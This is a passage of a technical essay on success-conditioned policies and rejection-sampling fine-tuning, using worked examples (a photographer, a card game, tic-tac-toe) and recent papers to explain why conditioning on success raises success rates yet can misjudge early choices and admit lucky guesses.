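Belief in a clear road rose to 1 because a blocked road ruled out success. Suppose instead that on one blocked day in twenty, an ibex wanders down to the rockfall and the photographer gets her picture. Out of 200 risky days, she now succeeds on 30 of the 60 with a clear road and on 7 of the 140 with a blocked one. Given the risky plan and success, the probability of a clear road is 30/37, or about 0.81.

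The odds explain why it is still so high. Before conditioning, they are 3 to 7 in favour of a clear road. She is ten times as likely to succeed when the road is clear, 0.5 against 0.05, so conditioning multiplies the odds by 10 and they become 30 to 7. Changing how often she succeeds on blocked days changes this ratio:

| Success rate on blocked days | Belief in a clear road, given success | Success weight of risky | True value of risky |
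|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.150 | 0.300 |
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.185 | 0.335 |
| 25% | 0.46 | 0.325 | 0.475 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.500 | 0.650 |

As her success rate on blocked days rises, the belief falls back towards the true figure of 0.3. It reaches 0.3 when she succeeds on half of the blocked days, because with a coin toss at the fork the road then makes no difference to her chances. The success weight is 0.15 too low in every row, because that gap comes from the fork and she reaches the fork equally often in each row.

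The two biases therefore have separate causes. The forecast's optimism about the road depends on how much the road matters to success, while the shortfall in the success weight depends on how much the later choice matters and how often the agent gets to make it. In the last row of the table, the belief about the road is exactly right, but the success weight is still too low. In the shopkeeper's boat example, the success weight was correct, but the belief about the sea was too optimistic.

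At 5 per cent, the photographer still ranks the plans wrongly, because 0.185 is below the safe plan's 0.25, while the true value of 0.335 is above it. Her ranking becomes correct once she succeeds on more than one blocked day in seven.

### Which beliefs the agent can make true

In the original example, the forecast for a risky day predicts that the photographer will take the upper track and that the road will be clear. Conditioning on success makes both uncertain predictions certain. The prediction about her choice then comes true, because at the fork she conditions on success again and so follows the predicted policy.

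The forecast matches her choices even when neither track is perfect. Suppose she succeeded on 80 per cent of her trips along the upper track and 40 per cent along the lower one. The forecast would then give the upper track a probability of 2/3 at the fork, and she would take it two times in three. An agent that keeps conditioning on the same goal can therefore trust the forecast of its own choices in any state it reaches.

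The forecast has no comparable connection to the road. The road is blocked on 70 per cent of days, however often she concludes that it must be clear. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) call this mistake optimistic inference in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also points out that it amounts to assuming some control over chance.

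In Levine's more exact description of the assumption, the agent reasons as if it could control the dynamics as well as its actions, but with a penalty that depends on how far it moves the dynamics from their true values. The belief stopped at 0.81 when success on blocked days was possible because the penalty for moving it further would have exceeded the gain. When rewards add up over an episode, the same assumption can lead an agent to prefer bad gambles. Levine's remedy is to hold the dynamics at their true values and let inference change only the actions. In the photographer's forecast, this means resetting the probability of a clear road to 0.3 and keeping the upper track at 1, which gives the correct value of 0.30.

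Repeating the conditioning corrects the bias about her choices but makes her more optimistic about the road. In the version where she succeeds on 5 per cent of blocked days, using the conditioned policy as the new prior means that she always takes the upper track. A clear road then leads to success with probability 1, up from 0.5, while a blocked road still does so with probability 0.05. Success now multiplies the odds of a clear road by 20, so her belief in a clear road, given success, rises from 0.81 to 0.90. As her decisions improve, a larger share of her successes falls on days with a clear road, and her successful days become even less typical of the weather on the pass.

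### The success rate still rises

In the original example, the photographer started with a success rate of 0.20. Under the conditioned policy it is 0.625 × 0.25 + 0.375 × 0.30, or about 0.269. So she does considerably better, even though her morning choice has moved towards the worse plan. Changing one decision at a time shows where the gain comes from:

| In the morning | At the fork | Success rate |
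|---|---|---|
| coin toss | coin toss | 0.200 |
| conditioned | coin toss | 0.213 |
| coin toss | conditioned | 0.275 |
| conditioned | conditioned | 0.269 |

Each change helps by itself, but she does slightly better with the change at the fork alone than with both. If she flips a coin at the fork, the safe plan is better, so moving towards it helps. But once she always takes the upper track, the risky plan is better, and the same move lowers her success rate by about 0.006. The much larger gain at the fork makes up for this loss. Later gains always offset such losses, because Russo proves that conditioning every decision gives at least the success rate of conditioning only the current one.

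The best policy is to drive to the pass every day and take the upper track whenever the road is clear, which succeeds 30 per cent of the time. To get closer to it, the photographer can keep a new record under the conditioned policy and condition again:

| Rounds of conditioning | Probability of the risky plan | Probability of the upper track at the fork | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.200 |
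| 1 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.419 | 1 | 0.271 |
| 3 | 0.464 | 1 | 0.273 |
| 4 | 0.509 | 1 | 0.275 |
| 10 | 0.756 | 1 | 0.288 |
| 20 | 0.950 | 1 | 0.298 |

From the second round on, her prior policy already takes the upper track, so the success weight of the risky plan is its true value of 0.30. Each round then multiplies the odds of the risky plan by 0.30 / 0.25, or 1.2. She needs three of these rounds to make up for the first, and progress after that is slow because the plans are nearly equally good. Shachter and Peot avoid this setback by solving the last decision first. If she settles on the upper track before she conditions the morning's choice on success, the risky plan immediately gets a probability of 0.30 / 0.55, or 0.545.

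Each new record must include the failures. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* states explicitly that during retraining the agent collects unsuccessful episodes as well as successful ones, so that the data still reflect the true dynamics. If the photographer instead kept only her 80 successful days and treated them as a fair sample, both plans would appear to work every time. The success weights would then be equal, as in the stock trader's records, so the probability of the risky plan would stay at 0.375 however often she repeated the calculation.

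## Training a language model on its own successful answers

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws the next token from those probabilities. Developers can improve the model by letting it answer each question several times, keeping the answers that pass a check, and training it to imitate them. The check might compare a final number with an answer key or run code against tests.

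Researchers usually call this *rejection sampling fine-tuning*. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as a standard way to train agents built on language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a variant in which a second model scores the answers and the developer keeps the best ones.

The successful answers can also come from another model, the teacher, in which case the prior policy is the teacher's. *Marathoner* (2026) had a teacher model, Kimi K3, attempt 53,000 tasks through each of three agent programs, then trained its own model on the 40,820 attempts that passed every test.

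### From filtered answers to token probabilities

Suppose that a model answers the question "Is 91 a prime number?" a hundred times. The correct answer is no, because 91 is 7 × 13. To keep the example small, let each answer consist of two tokens, an opening word and a verdict:

| Opening | Verdict | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dividing" | no | 36 | 36 |
| "Dividing" | yes | 4 | 0 |
| "Probably" | no | 24 | 24 |
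| "Probably" | yes | 36 | 0 |

The state is the question plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Answers that open with "Dividing" are correct 90 per cent of the time, and those that open with "Probably" are correct 40 per cent of the time. Of the 60 correct answers in every 100, 36 open with "Dividing", so conditioning on success raises the probability of "Dividing" from 0.4 to 0.6. Every correct answer continues with "no" after either opening, so the probability of "no" rises to 1.

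Training on the 60 correct answers moves the model's probabilities toward these same numbers. Training lowers the model's *loss*, which is the sum, over the tokens in each kept answer, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives each token. In any state, the loss is lowest when the model's probability for each token equals the token's frequency at that point in the kept answers. That frequency is π₊(a | s), so Russo describes this kind of training as an approximation to the success-conditioned policy. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) derives the equivalent result for whole answers and notes that several well-known methods, including STaR and ReST, follow this pattern.

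The model never trains on the incorrect answers, but they still matter. Of the hundred answers, 60 open with "Probably", but only 24 of those are correct, so the other 36 are filtered out. In later rounds, the developer samples new answers from the current model, including incorrect ones, and then filters again.

### Why the success rate cannot fall

When the photographer conditioned on success, her morning choice moved towards the worse plan, but her success rate rose from 0.20 to 0.269. Russo proves that conditioning on success can never lower the success rate, however many decisions there are and however random the dynamics. Russo first analyzes each state separately and then adds up the results.

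The *advantage* of an action is its success weight minus the average for the state:

A(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s)

The calculation for a single choice also applies in each state. The new policy's *relative advantage*, its average advantage divided by v(s), equals the action-influence.

So does the sum of the squared changes in probability, each divided by the prior probability. This sum is the *chi-squared distance* between the two policies. In every state, therefore,

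relative advantage = chi-squared distance = action-influence

For the shopkeeper's single choice, this was enough to show that her success rate would rise. With several decisions, the argument has a gap, because q(s, a) assumes that the prior policy makes all later choices. The new policy makes those choices differently and also reaches the states with different frequencies.

A standard result called the performance difference lemma supplies the missing step. Suppose the photographer follows her new policy but keeps track of the probability that she would get her picture if she went back to tossing coins from that moment on. In the morning this probability is 0.20. If she picks the risky plan, it drops to 0.15. A clear road then raises it to 0.50, and a blocked one lowers it to 0. If the road is clear and she takes the upper track, it rises to 1. At the end of the day it is 1 if she has her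 picture and 0 if she doesn't, so its average final value is the success rate of the new policy.

The state of the road makes the number jump, but on average it stays where it was, since 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.15. Only her own choices change the average, and each changes it by the advantage of the action she takes. The total gain is therefore the sum of the average advantages over all the states she visits. Substituting the result for single states gives

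new rate − old rate = sum over states of d(s) × v(s) × I(s)

Here d(s) is the expected number of visits to state s under the new policy and the true dynamics, and I(s) is the action-influence. None of these factors can be negative, so the success rate cannot fall. For the photographer, the sum has two terms:

| State | Visits per day, d(s) | v(s) | Action-influence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 1 | 0.20 | 0.0625 | 0.01250 |
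| Fork | 0.1125 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.05625 |

The gains add up to 0.06875, which takes the rate from 0.20 to 0.26875.

The predicted success rate depends on which visits the photographer counts. She passed through the fork on 37.5 per cent of her successful days. If she put 0.375 into the table instead of 0.1125, she would predict a success rate of 40 per cent, although even the best possible policy succeeds only 30 per cent of the time.

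The theorem shows that luck in the successful records cannot make the new policy worse than the old one, although critics often cite this luck to argue that conditioning on success is unsound over many steps. Russo attributes the failures other researchers have reported in random environments to a success event, such as a very high score, that doesn't match the real goal. The theorem doesn't show how far either policy is from the best one, and a single decision can still get worse, as the photographer's morning choice did.

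Russo also shows that, among all policies within a certain chi-squared distance of the old one, the updated policy π₊ has the largest gain, as estimated using the old policy's visits to each state. The permitted distance is the total action-influence along successful trajectories, so the data determine it and the developer doesn't have to choose it.

A chi-squared limit tightly restricts how much the probability of a rare action can rise. If the old policy chooses an action once in 10,000 times, a chi-squared limit of 1 allows the action's probability to rise to about 1 per cent. If the limit of 1 applied instead to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the old, as in some related methods, the probability could rise to about 16 per cent. A model trained on its successes will therefore stay close to what it already tends to write.

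Developers can measure this movement without collecting new answers by comparing the two models' next-token probabilities along the successful answers and adding up the chi-squared distances. For the photographer, the total is 0.0625 + 0.375 × 1, or about 0.44, which gives an estimated relative gain of 44 per cent, compared with a real gain of 34 per cent. The estimate is too high because it relies on visits under the old policy, when she reached the fork on 15 per cent of days. This error does not occur when there is only one decision.

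### Why text is a favourable case

Adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, so the dynamics are deterministic. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* proves in general that an agent in this position reproduces the successful trajectories exactly. In the example, the conditioned model is now always right about 91. It writes "Dividing … no" 60 per cent of the time and "Probably … no" 40 per cent, matching their shares of the correct answers.

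An exact copy of the success-conditioned policy would answer every training question correctly, as long as the old model got it right at least occasionally and the check depends only on the text. Real models fall short of this because they learn from a limited number of samples and use the same parameters for every question. Developers also care mostly about questions that were not in the training set. Russo's paper contains no experiments and, apart from one error bound, does not address these problems.

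Another advantage of training a model on its own answers is that only the text so far and the random draw influenced its choice of each token. It had no private information like that of the sailor who could read the sea. Private information could become a problem again if the answers were written by a teacher who had seen the answer key.

The choice of question can still introduce luck. Suppose a developer has equal numbers of easy questions, which the model gets right 90 per cent of the time, and hard ones, which it gets right 10 per cent of the time. Only one correct answer in ten belongs to a hard question, although the trained model will face hard questions half the time. Russo states that with deterministic transitions the successful records and the new policy's own runs visit the same states equally often. This is true for each question separately, but not for a mixture of easy and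 hard questions. The developer can correct the imbalance by keeping the same number of correct answers for each question, if each question has enough.

In practice, this training does seem to work less well on hard tasks. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) describes agents that repeatedly attempt tasks and train on their successes. A small model can eventually outperform the expert it first learned from, but the returns diminish on harder subtasks, as other researchers had found.

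Filtering can even remove useful material. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered solutions scored 50.0 per cent on the AIME25 mathematics test, while one trained only on the 421 correct solutions scored 43.3 per cent. On another test the scores were 53.3 and 33.3 per cent. The filter had mainly removed long, exploratory solutions to difficult problems. The comparison is hard to interpret because the unfiltered set was more than twice as large and because AIME25 has only 30 problems, so the models' scores on it differ by two problems. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes unlimited data.

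### Tool calls, users and web pages

Many language models now also act on the world outside their own text by searching the web, running commands or talking to customers. The response they get becomes part of the next state. The same search may return a useful page today and an error tomorrow, so the record of a successful episode contains responses that the model cannot make happen again.

A model trained to predict every token in the successful records, including the tools' replies, learns the posterior dynamics and will expect tools to work more often than they do. Leaving the replies out of the loss avoids this, because the model then learns only from its own tokens.

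Even so, the successful records have the wrong mixture of situations, and Russo gives a bound on the damage. Let Δ be the amount by which the trained model's loss on successful trajectories exceeds that of the exact policy π₊. The success rates of the two then differ by at most

√(M × Δ / 2)

The distribution-shift ratio M is the largest value, across all states, of the number of visits under π₊ divided by the number of visits in successful episodes. The paper's main text inverts this fraction, but the proof requires the form given here. The loss measures mistakes in the states that successful episodes visited, while the trained model's performance depends on its mistakes in the states it visits itself. The danger therefore comes from states that are common in use but rare in the training data.

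At the photographer's fork, the ratio is 0.1125 / 0.375, or 0.3. She has more practice there than she needs, which does no harm, and M is 1 because the morning occurs once in every episode. The blocked road can be a problem, though. Suppose that, in the version in which she succeeds on one blocked day in twenty, she has to choose where to wait by the rockfall. The road is blocked on 7 of her 87 successful days, about 8 per cent, but it will be blocked on 30 per cent of days under the new policy. M rises to 3.7, and for a loss gap of 0.02, the bound on the difference in success rates grows from 0.10 to 0.19.

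The same problem affects agents that use tools. Episodes with error messages or outages succeed less often, so the filter removes most of the examples from which the model could learn to recover.

For a single text question M is 1, and for the mixture of easy and hard questions it is 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. In both cases the bound is loose when answers are long, because the loss adds up over the tokens. An excess of 0.001 per token over 1,000 tokens gives a Δ of 1, and the bound then allows a difference of up to 0.71 even if M is 1.

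A different argument covers a model that has learned only part of what π₊ would do. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), building on work by Qin and Springenberg, starts from the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, which holds for every positive number u. Let u be the new probability of a successful trajectory divided by its old probability. Averaging over the successful trajectories gives

new rate ≥ old rate × (1 + average rise in log-probability)

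The dynamics are the same before and after training, so they cancel in the ratio, and random replies from tools do not weaken the result. For the photographer, the right-hand side is 0.258, slightly below her true new rate of 0.269. Any training that makes the old policy's successes more probable on average must therefore raise the success rate. But this average is over every success the old policy could have produced, and a model can memorize its training examples without raising that average.

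There is little direct evidence on how much luck in the environment matters in practice. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained agents on filtered successes while varying how random their environment was. *BrowserAgent* (2025) reports good results from success-filtered training on web browsing, but those results don't separate the effect of luck from that of skill. Some popular test environments can't be used to separate them. *TrajEvolve* (2026) points out that in two of these, ALFWorld and WebShop, repeating the same actions always leads to the same states.

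The closest experiment, reported in *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026), uses a different training method. Sakib trained a small language model to handle requests such as refunds and cancellations in a simulated office with thirteen tools. Eligible tool calls went wrong 25 per cent of the time, for example because of an error, an outage or out-of-date information. To measure luck, Sakib drew eight patterns of faults for each of 16 tasks and had a fixed version of the model try the task eight times under each pattern.

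The pattern of faults explained between 33 and 38 per cent of the variance in success before training, and between 44 and 53 per cent after. As the model improved, more of the remaining variation in success depended on luck. The photographer's successes changed in a similar way when she stopped making mistakes at the fork. The percentages do not carry over to other settings, because Sakib chose the faults so that luck would matter.

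The training method in this experiment compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. When all the attempts in a group faced the same faults, the final success rate under faults was 66.8 per cent, against 61.8 per cent when each attempt had its own faults. Shared faults gave the higher rate in all three pairs of runs, but the experiment missed the main target for learning progress that Sakib had set in advance. Models trained without any faults reached 56.4 per cent on the same test. This result fits the idea that agents need practice with errors, though it comes from only two runs.

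### Right answers by lucky guesses

In the example with the number 91, 24 of the 60 correct answers opened with "Probably", and we can suppose these were guesses. Unlike a lucky web search, a lucky guess works every time the model repeats it on the same question, because "no" is always the right answer for 91. The same guess is wrong on the next question, when the number is 97.

How much guessing the filter lets through depends on the model's ability. Let α be the probability that a sampled solution is sound, and let ε be the probability that an unsound one passes the check anyway. If all sound solutions pass, then by Bayes' rule the share of unsound solutions among those kept is

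(1 − α) × ε / (α + (1 − α) × ε)

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this formula for mathematical reasoning and shows that the share rises as α falls. If one unsound solution in ten passes, the shares are:

| Sound solutions before filtering | Unsound solutions among those kept |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 1% | 91% |

Sampling more answers to a hard question therefore also lets more unsound solutions pass. In 64 attempts at a question in the last row, the developer can expect fewer than one sound solution and about six unsound ones that pass.

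When the questions vary, conditioning on success still reduces guessing, although lucky guesses slow the improvement. Suppose that half of the numbers are prime, and that the model guesses without knowing which 60 per cent of the time and otherwise divides. Guesses succeed 50 per cent of the time and division 90 per cent, for an overall success rate of 66 per cent. After one round, the share of guesses falls to 45 per cent and the success rate rises to 72 per cent. Each round multiplies the odds of dividing by 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, so after six rounds guesses make up about 4 per cent of answers.

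Training a model on its own successful answers helps only if sound reasoning succeeds more often than the alternatives. A faulty method that reaches the right answer just as often has the same success weight, so the filter cannot separate the two. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) identifies six kinds of faulty reasoning behind correct answers from one small model. In one kind, called miracle steps, the solution jumps to a crucial step or to the final answer in a way that human readers could not follow.

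Some developers add further checks. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) drew four solutions per question, used another language model to judge the reasoning, and preferred questions on which the retained solutions agreed, treating agreement as a sign that the answer was not a lucky guess. Agreement is good evidence against random guessing, since four random guesses between two options are all correct only one time in sixteen. It is weaker evidence against a fixed habit, such as always answering "no". For example, *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) found mathematics problems on which a model often failed and gave nearly the same wrong answer each time.

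A check can also reject correct answers, which does less harm. If it wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten at random, all success weights shrink by the same factor, so π₊ stays the same and the developer only loses some data. Methods that compare attempts within a group are more sensitive to this error. When Sakib had the grader reject one correct answer in ten, 56 per cent of the groups in which all eight attempts were correct had differences in reward that came only from grading errors.

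### Repeating the training

Developers often sample, filter and train several times. Brun and Sun's convergence result for a single choice also holds for many decisions, as long as the conditioning is exact. An earlier proof by Štrupl and colleagues, for an equivalent update, shows that the remaining gap to the best policy eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round, but not how many rounds pass before this begins. Brun and Sun give an explicit limit for problems in which later rewards count for less. The number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best value is at most proportional to 1/εᵖ, where the exponent p depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily large. If each step's delay reduces a reward by 10 per cent, and the best first action is worth at least 0.5 in every state, their formula gives a p of about 98. This is a worst-case guarantee, and typical problems may need far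 fewer rounds; the photographer came within 0.003 of the best success rate in twenty rounds. Standard planning methods that are given the dynamics have much better guarantees, with a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

The convergence result assumes that the agent knows every success weight exactly. When the agent learns from samples instead, an action that by chance never appears in a successful answer is missing from the training data, and its probability can fall almost to zero even if it was the best action.

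Practical recipes differ from the exact procedure in other ways too. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains an agent to operate a computer, restarts each round from the same original model and trains it on the successes from all rounds so far, to keep errors from building up. The target is then a mixture of what worked for several policies. To get past a plateau, it later switches to reinforcement learning, in which the agent keeps practising and learns from the result of each attempt.

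Russo shows that the first small training step on fresh successes points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that directly raises the success rate, but is larger by a factor of one divided by the current success rate. If the developer collects new answers after every step, the two methods differ only in step size. But if the developer takes many steps on the same batch, the model moves towards π₊ for the policy that produced the batch. The effect of its improved later choices on the value of its earlier ones appears only in the next batch.

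## Card and board games that need several good moves in a row

The delay between better later choices and better earlier ones matters most in games where a strong opening pays off only if every later move is right. Douglas and colleagues illustrate it with a small card game. In each of three rounds, the player picks a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. A game that starts with a heart wins with probability 1/2, whatever the player picks afterwards. Any other game loses. Suppose that the players toss a coin for every card, and that a record of 800 games looks like this:

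| Cards | Games | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| three diamonds | 100 | 100 |
| diamond first, at least one heart later | 300 | 0 |
| heart first | 400 | 200 |

Starting with a diamond won 100 games out of 400, so its success weight is 1/4, compared with 1/2 for starting with a heart. Of the 300 wins, 100 began with a diamond, so the success-conditioned policy starts with a diamond only one time in three.

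Suppose a new player follows that policy, conditioning on success again before each card. If she starts with a diamond, she is certain to win, because every winning game that began with a diamond continued with two more. She wins only half the games she starts with a heart, yet she starts with a heart two times in three. Her success rate is therefore 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. This is well above the coin-tossing players' 3/8, but she could win every game by always starting with a diamond.

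The photographer undervalued the mountain pass for the same reason, but rockfall complicated her case. The card game has no chance events between moves, so the whole error comes from the later choices, and it grows with the number of good moves that have to follow. If a win took ten diamonds in a row, a coin-tossing player who started with a diamond would win one game in 512. The success-conditioned policy would then start with a diamond only once in 257 games, although a player who started with one and kept playing diamonds would be certain to win.

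The error can also arise when some of the recorded players are good. Douglas and colleagues describe records in which a few experts and many poor players open with the same move, so the move mostly indicates a poor player. Suppose that one player in ten always plays three diamonds and the others choose by tossing a coin. Games that start with a diamond then win about 39 per cent of the time, which is still less often than games that start with a heart. Games that start with a diamond win more often only when more than one player in five is an expert. A larger model or a longer record of the same players would not help, because the predicted frequencies are already correct.

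### Two questions about an opening move

*Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* separates two questions that an agent might ask about its next action:

- Which action leads to success if the later choices follow the prior policy?
- Which action leads to success if the later choices follow the success-conditioned policy itself?

Conditioning on success evaluates a move as if the prior policy will choose the later moves. An agent that conditions again at every move needs to evaluate the move under its own policy instead. Predictor-policy incoherence is this mismatch between the predictor, which models how the recorded players behave, and the policy, which is what the agent does with that model. Commenting on the forum LessWrong as Raymond D, Douglas says that such a model works out "what action do I expect to see from agents that win". He adds that it chooses from moment to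 moment and may be wrong about what it will do later.

The agent can answer the question about its own policy by starting from the last decision and working backwards, as Shachter and Peot did, even though the answer depends on the policy it is trying to find. In the card game, this gives the opening diamond a value of 1 and the opening heart a value of 1/2. With equal prior probabilities, an agent that chooses in proportion to these values starts with a diamond two times in three.

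A policy that is consistent with its own future in this way is *coherent*, but it need not be the best policy. The coherent card player succeeds 5/6 of the time. She still starts with a heart one time in three, because she picks each option in proportion to its chance of success instead of always taking the better one.

The runner in the mountain race makes the same mistake as the card player. With success weights of 1/2 for the ridge and 3/4 for the forest, the conditioned policy takes the ridge with probability 2/5. A coherent runner gives the ridge a weight of 1 and so takes it with probability 4/7.

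### Too cautious and too optimistic

Critics have called conditioning on success both too cautious and too optimistic. Both criticisms are right, but they apply to different numbers, as in the photographer's case. The weight of the opening card is cautious because it averages over mediocre later play, while the forecast from winning games is optimistic because it assumes good later play. Given a diamond first and a win, the forecast gives two more diamonds a probability of 1, and a player who keeps conditioning will indeed play them.

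But the forecast is wrong about the heart. It also gives the heart a value of 1, as it did for the photographer's hut, although a heart wins only half the time.

The forecast is also misleading when somebody else makes the later choices, as with the photographer's assistant. If a friend takes over after the first card and picks a diamond with probability r each time, starting with a diamond wins with probability r², which is better than starting with the heart only when r is above about 0.71. The same problem arises if a developer conditions a model on winning to choose its opening move and then lets the unconditioned model finish the game.

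The player's own mistakes also count. In the ten-card version, nine more diamonds have to follow the first, so starting with a diamond is the better choice only if the player gets each of them right with probability above about 0.93. A less reliable player is right to be cautious. Caution is incoherent only when it comes from underestimating how well one will play later.

### Retraining on the agent's own games

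If the player records new games under her new policy, losses included, and conditions again, the estimate catches up:

| Rounds of conditioning | Probability of diamond first | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

The first round halves the odds of a diamond, because the players in the original record chose their later cards at random. After that, everyone in the record who started with a diamond also finished with diamonds and won, so each further round doubles the odds. The success rate rises every round, as Russo's theorem guarantees, even in the first, when the opening gets worse. In the ten-card version, the first round cuts the odds to 1 in 256, and the player needs eight more rounds to get back to even odds.

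As with the shopkeeper's parcels, conditioning once on a run of successes gives the same probabilities as conditioning repeatedly on a single success. If a coin-tossing player writes down three cards, plays the same three in four separate games and wins all four, the probability that the first card was a diamond is 4/5. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* proves the general result for deterministic dynamics: k rounds of retraining match a single round of conditioning in which every reward counts k times as much. According to the paper, a developer can therefore do the extra computation either once, by training the model on its own output, or at every use, by generating many attempts and keeping the best.

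Retraining twice and doubling the reward no longer match when chance decides the next state. In the paper's example, two rounds of retraining choose an action with probability 25/61 (about 0.410), while doubling the reward gives a slightly higher 7/17 (about 0.412). The results differ because retraining allows the two successes to come from different random next states, while doubling the reward requires both to come from the same one.

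Retraining also weakens bad habits, but this can take much longer. In his comments, Raymond D imagines a game in which 99 per cent of agents press a button that has a 1 per cent chance of destroying them. Half of the survivors win, as do half of the agents that never pressed it. Nearly all winners have therefore pressed the button, and a model conditioned on winning will press it too. This is not incoherence, because no later choice is involved. Each round of retraining multiplies the odds of pressing by 0.99, so it would take about 457 rounds to bring the probability down to one half.

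As with language models, retraining on a limited record can eliminate the best action. If players choose each card by coin toss in 500 games of the ten-card version, there is a 61 per cent chance that no game includes ten diamonds, so the record has no wins that start with a diamond.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of failure in small language models in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained the models on nine million text games in which a key usually opens a chest but sometimes stops working for good, and the player then needs a hammer. Under their typical rule, it is better to switch to the hammer after the key fails twice. They then trained the models further by comparing groups of attempts at each problem, as Sakib did.

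When the switch appeared in one in 23 decisions in the original games, nine out of ten training runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in at most one in 232, none of 90 runs did. In those runs, training kept rewarding the key, which cut the models' already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. With four to eight times as much training, 15 out of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before.

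The best predictor of whether a run would learn was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. A run had even odds of learning when that number was about 35. The experiment shows how retraining can entrench a familiar action before the better one has had a chance to succeed, but it doesn't measure incoherence.

Douglas and colleagues also suggest that developers might sometimes want to keep a model incoherent, because a model that misjudges which complex sequences of actions it could carry out may avoid some harmful plans. Developers could choose its training data with this in mind. Their theorem implies that this safeguard would weaken as the model trained on its own results.

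### Measuring incoherence

Douglas and colleagues measure incoherence by asking how much another round of conditioning would change the policy. In each state they take the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the conditioned policy from the current one, and add up the results:

κ(π) = sum over states of KL(π₊(· | s) ‖ π(· | s))

This measure is also affected by changes unrelated to later choices. The shopkeeper makes only one choice, so it cannot be incoherent, yet her original coin-tossing policy scores 0.057.

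*Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* revises the measure to separate coherence from optimality. It compares the policy with a target in which each action's probability is proportional to

q(s, a)^(1/δ)

Here q(s, a) is the probability of success when all later actions follow the policy being measured. A lower *temperature* δ makes the target favour better actions more strongly. The revised measure is the sum over states of the policy's divergence from its target, weighted by how often the policy visits each state. With δ set to 1, the shopkeeper's conditioned policy scores zero, as it should, and the card player's scores 0.231.

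The two measures behave differently as the card player retrains. For the original measure, the table counts only states from which she can still win:

| Rounds of conditioning | Original measure | Revised measure, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.057 | 0.059 |
| 3 | 0.044 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.134 |

The revised measure reaches zero when the player starts with a diamond two times in three, then rises even though she keeps improving. At this temperature the target still starts with a heart one time in three, so she moves away from it when she starts with a heart less often than that. A rising score at a fixed temperature therefore does not show that the policy is getting worse. The paper reports the same fall and rise in its own simulations, and proves that incoherence vanishes if the temperature falls towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

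The paper also tested the revised measure on 140 small, randomly generated decision problems with 4 to 122 states. In some of them, as in the card game, the best action when later play is random differs from the best action when later play is optimal. Incoherence after one round of conditioning tended to be higher where such differences were more common, but the correlation was moderate (0.395) and appeared only at temperatures near 1.

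The comparison matters because earlier work by Laidlaw and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with large neural networks tends to succeed when the two best actions agree and to fail when they don't. Incoherence might help explain that pattern, but its correlation with an estimate of Laidlaw's measure of difficulty was only 0.244.

Over four rounds of retraining, incoherence fell as returns rose, with an average correlation of 0.978 within each problem. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two quantities that both change steadily over a few rounds will nearly always be highly correlated. Longer runs would also have reached the point where incoherence rises again.

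### The tic-tac-toe experiment

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on a real game with a small transformer of 2.68 million parameters. They first trained it on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, with markers in the text showing who won. They then set the marker to a win for the model and let it play against an opponent that chose its squares at random. The researchers recorded 10,000 of these games, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated the process. A win scored 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0. The results are averages over four repetitions of the experiment, and the divergence is their original measure, estimated from play:

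| Model | Score, moving first | Score, moving second | Divergence, moving first | Divergence, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conditioned on winning | 0.713 | 0.615 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| after one round of fine-tuning | 0.823 | 0.678 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| after two rounds | 0.833 | 0.683 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

Without conditioning, the original model scored 0.573 moving first and 0.333 moving second, so conditioning on a win helped a great deal by itself. The first round of fine-tuning clearly helped too. The gains in the second round are about as large as chance would produce with 2,000 games per score in each repetition. Even after fine-tuning, the model did not win in at least one of every six games when it moved first against a random opponent.

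The divergence fell in the first round and rose in the second, and for the model moving first it ended higher than it started. Douglas and colleagues had said in advance that their theory predicts better play after each round but lower incoherence only in the long run. The scores support the prediction about play, but the divergence gives no evidence that incoherence was disappearing.

Fine-tuning the model on games it played while conditioned on winning should make its unconditioned play match its earlier conditioned play. After one round of fine-tuning, the unconditioned model scored 0.725 when moving first, close to the earlier conditioned model's 0.713. After two rounds it scored 0.768, well below the 0.823 of the conditioned model it was trained to copy, so the copying was incomplete.

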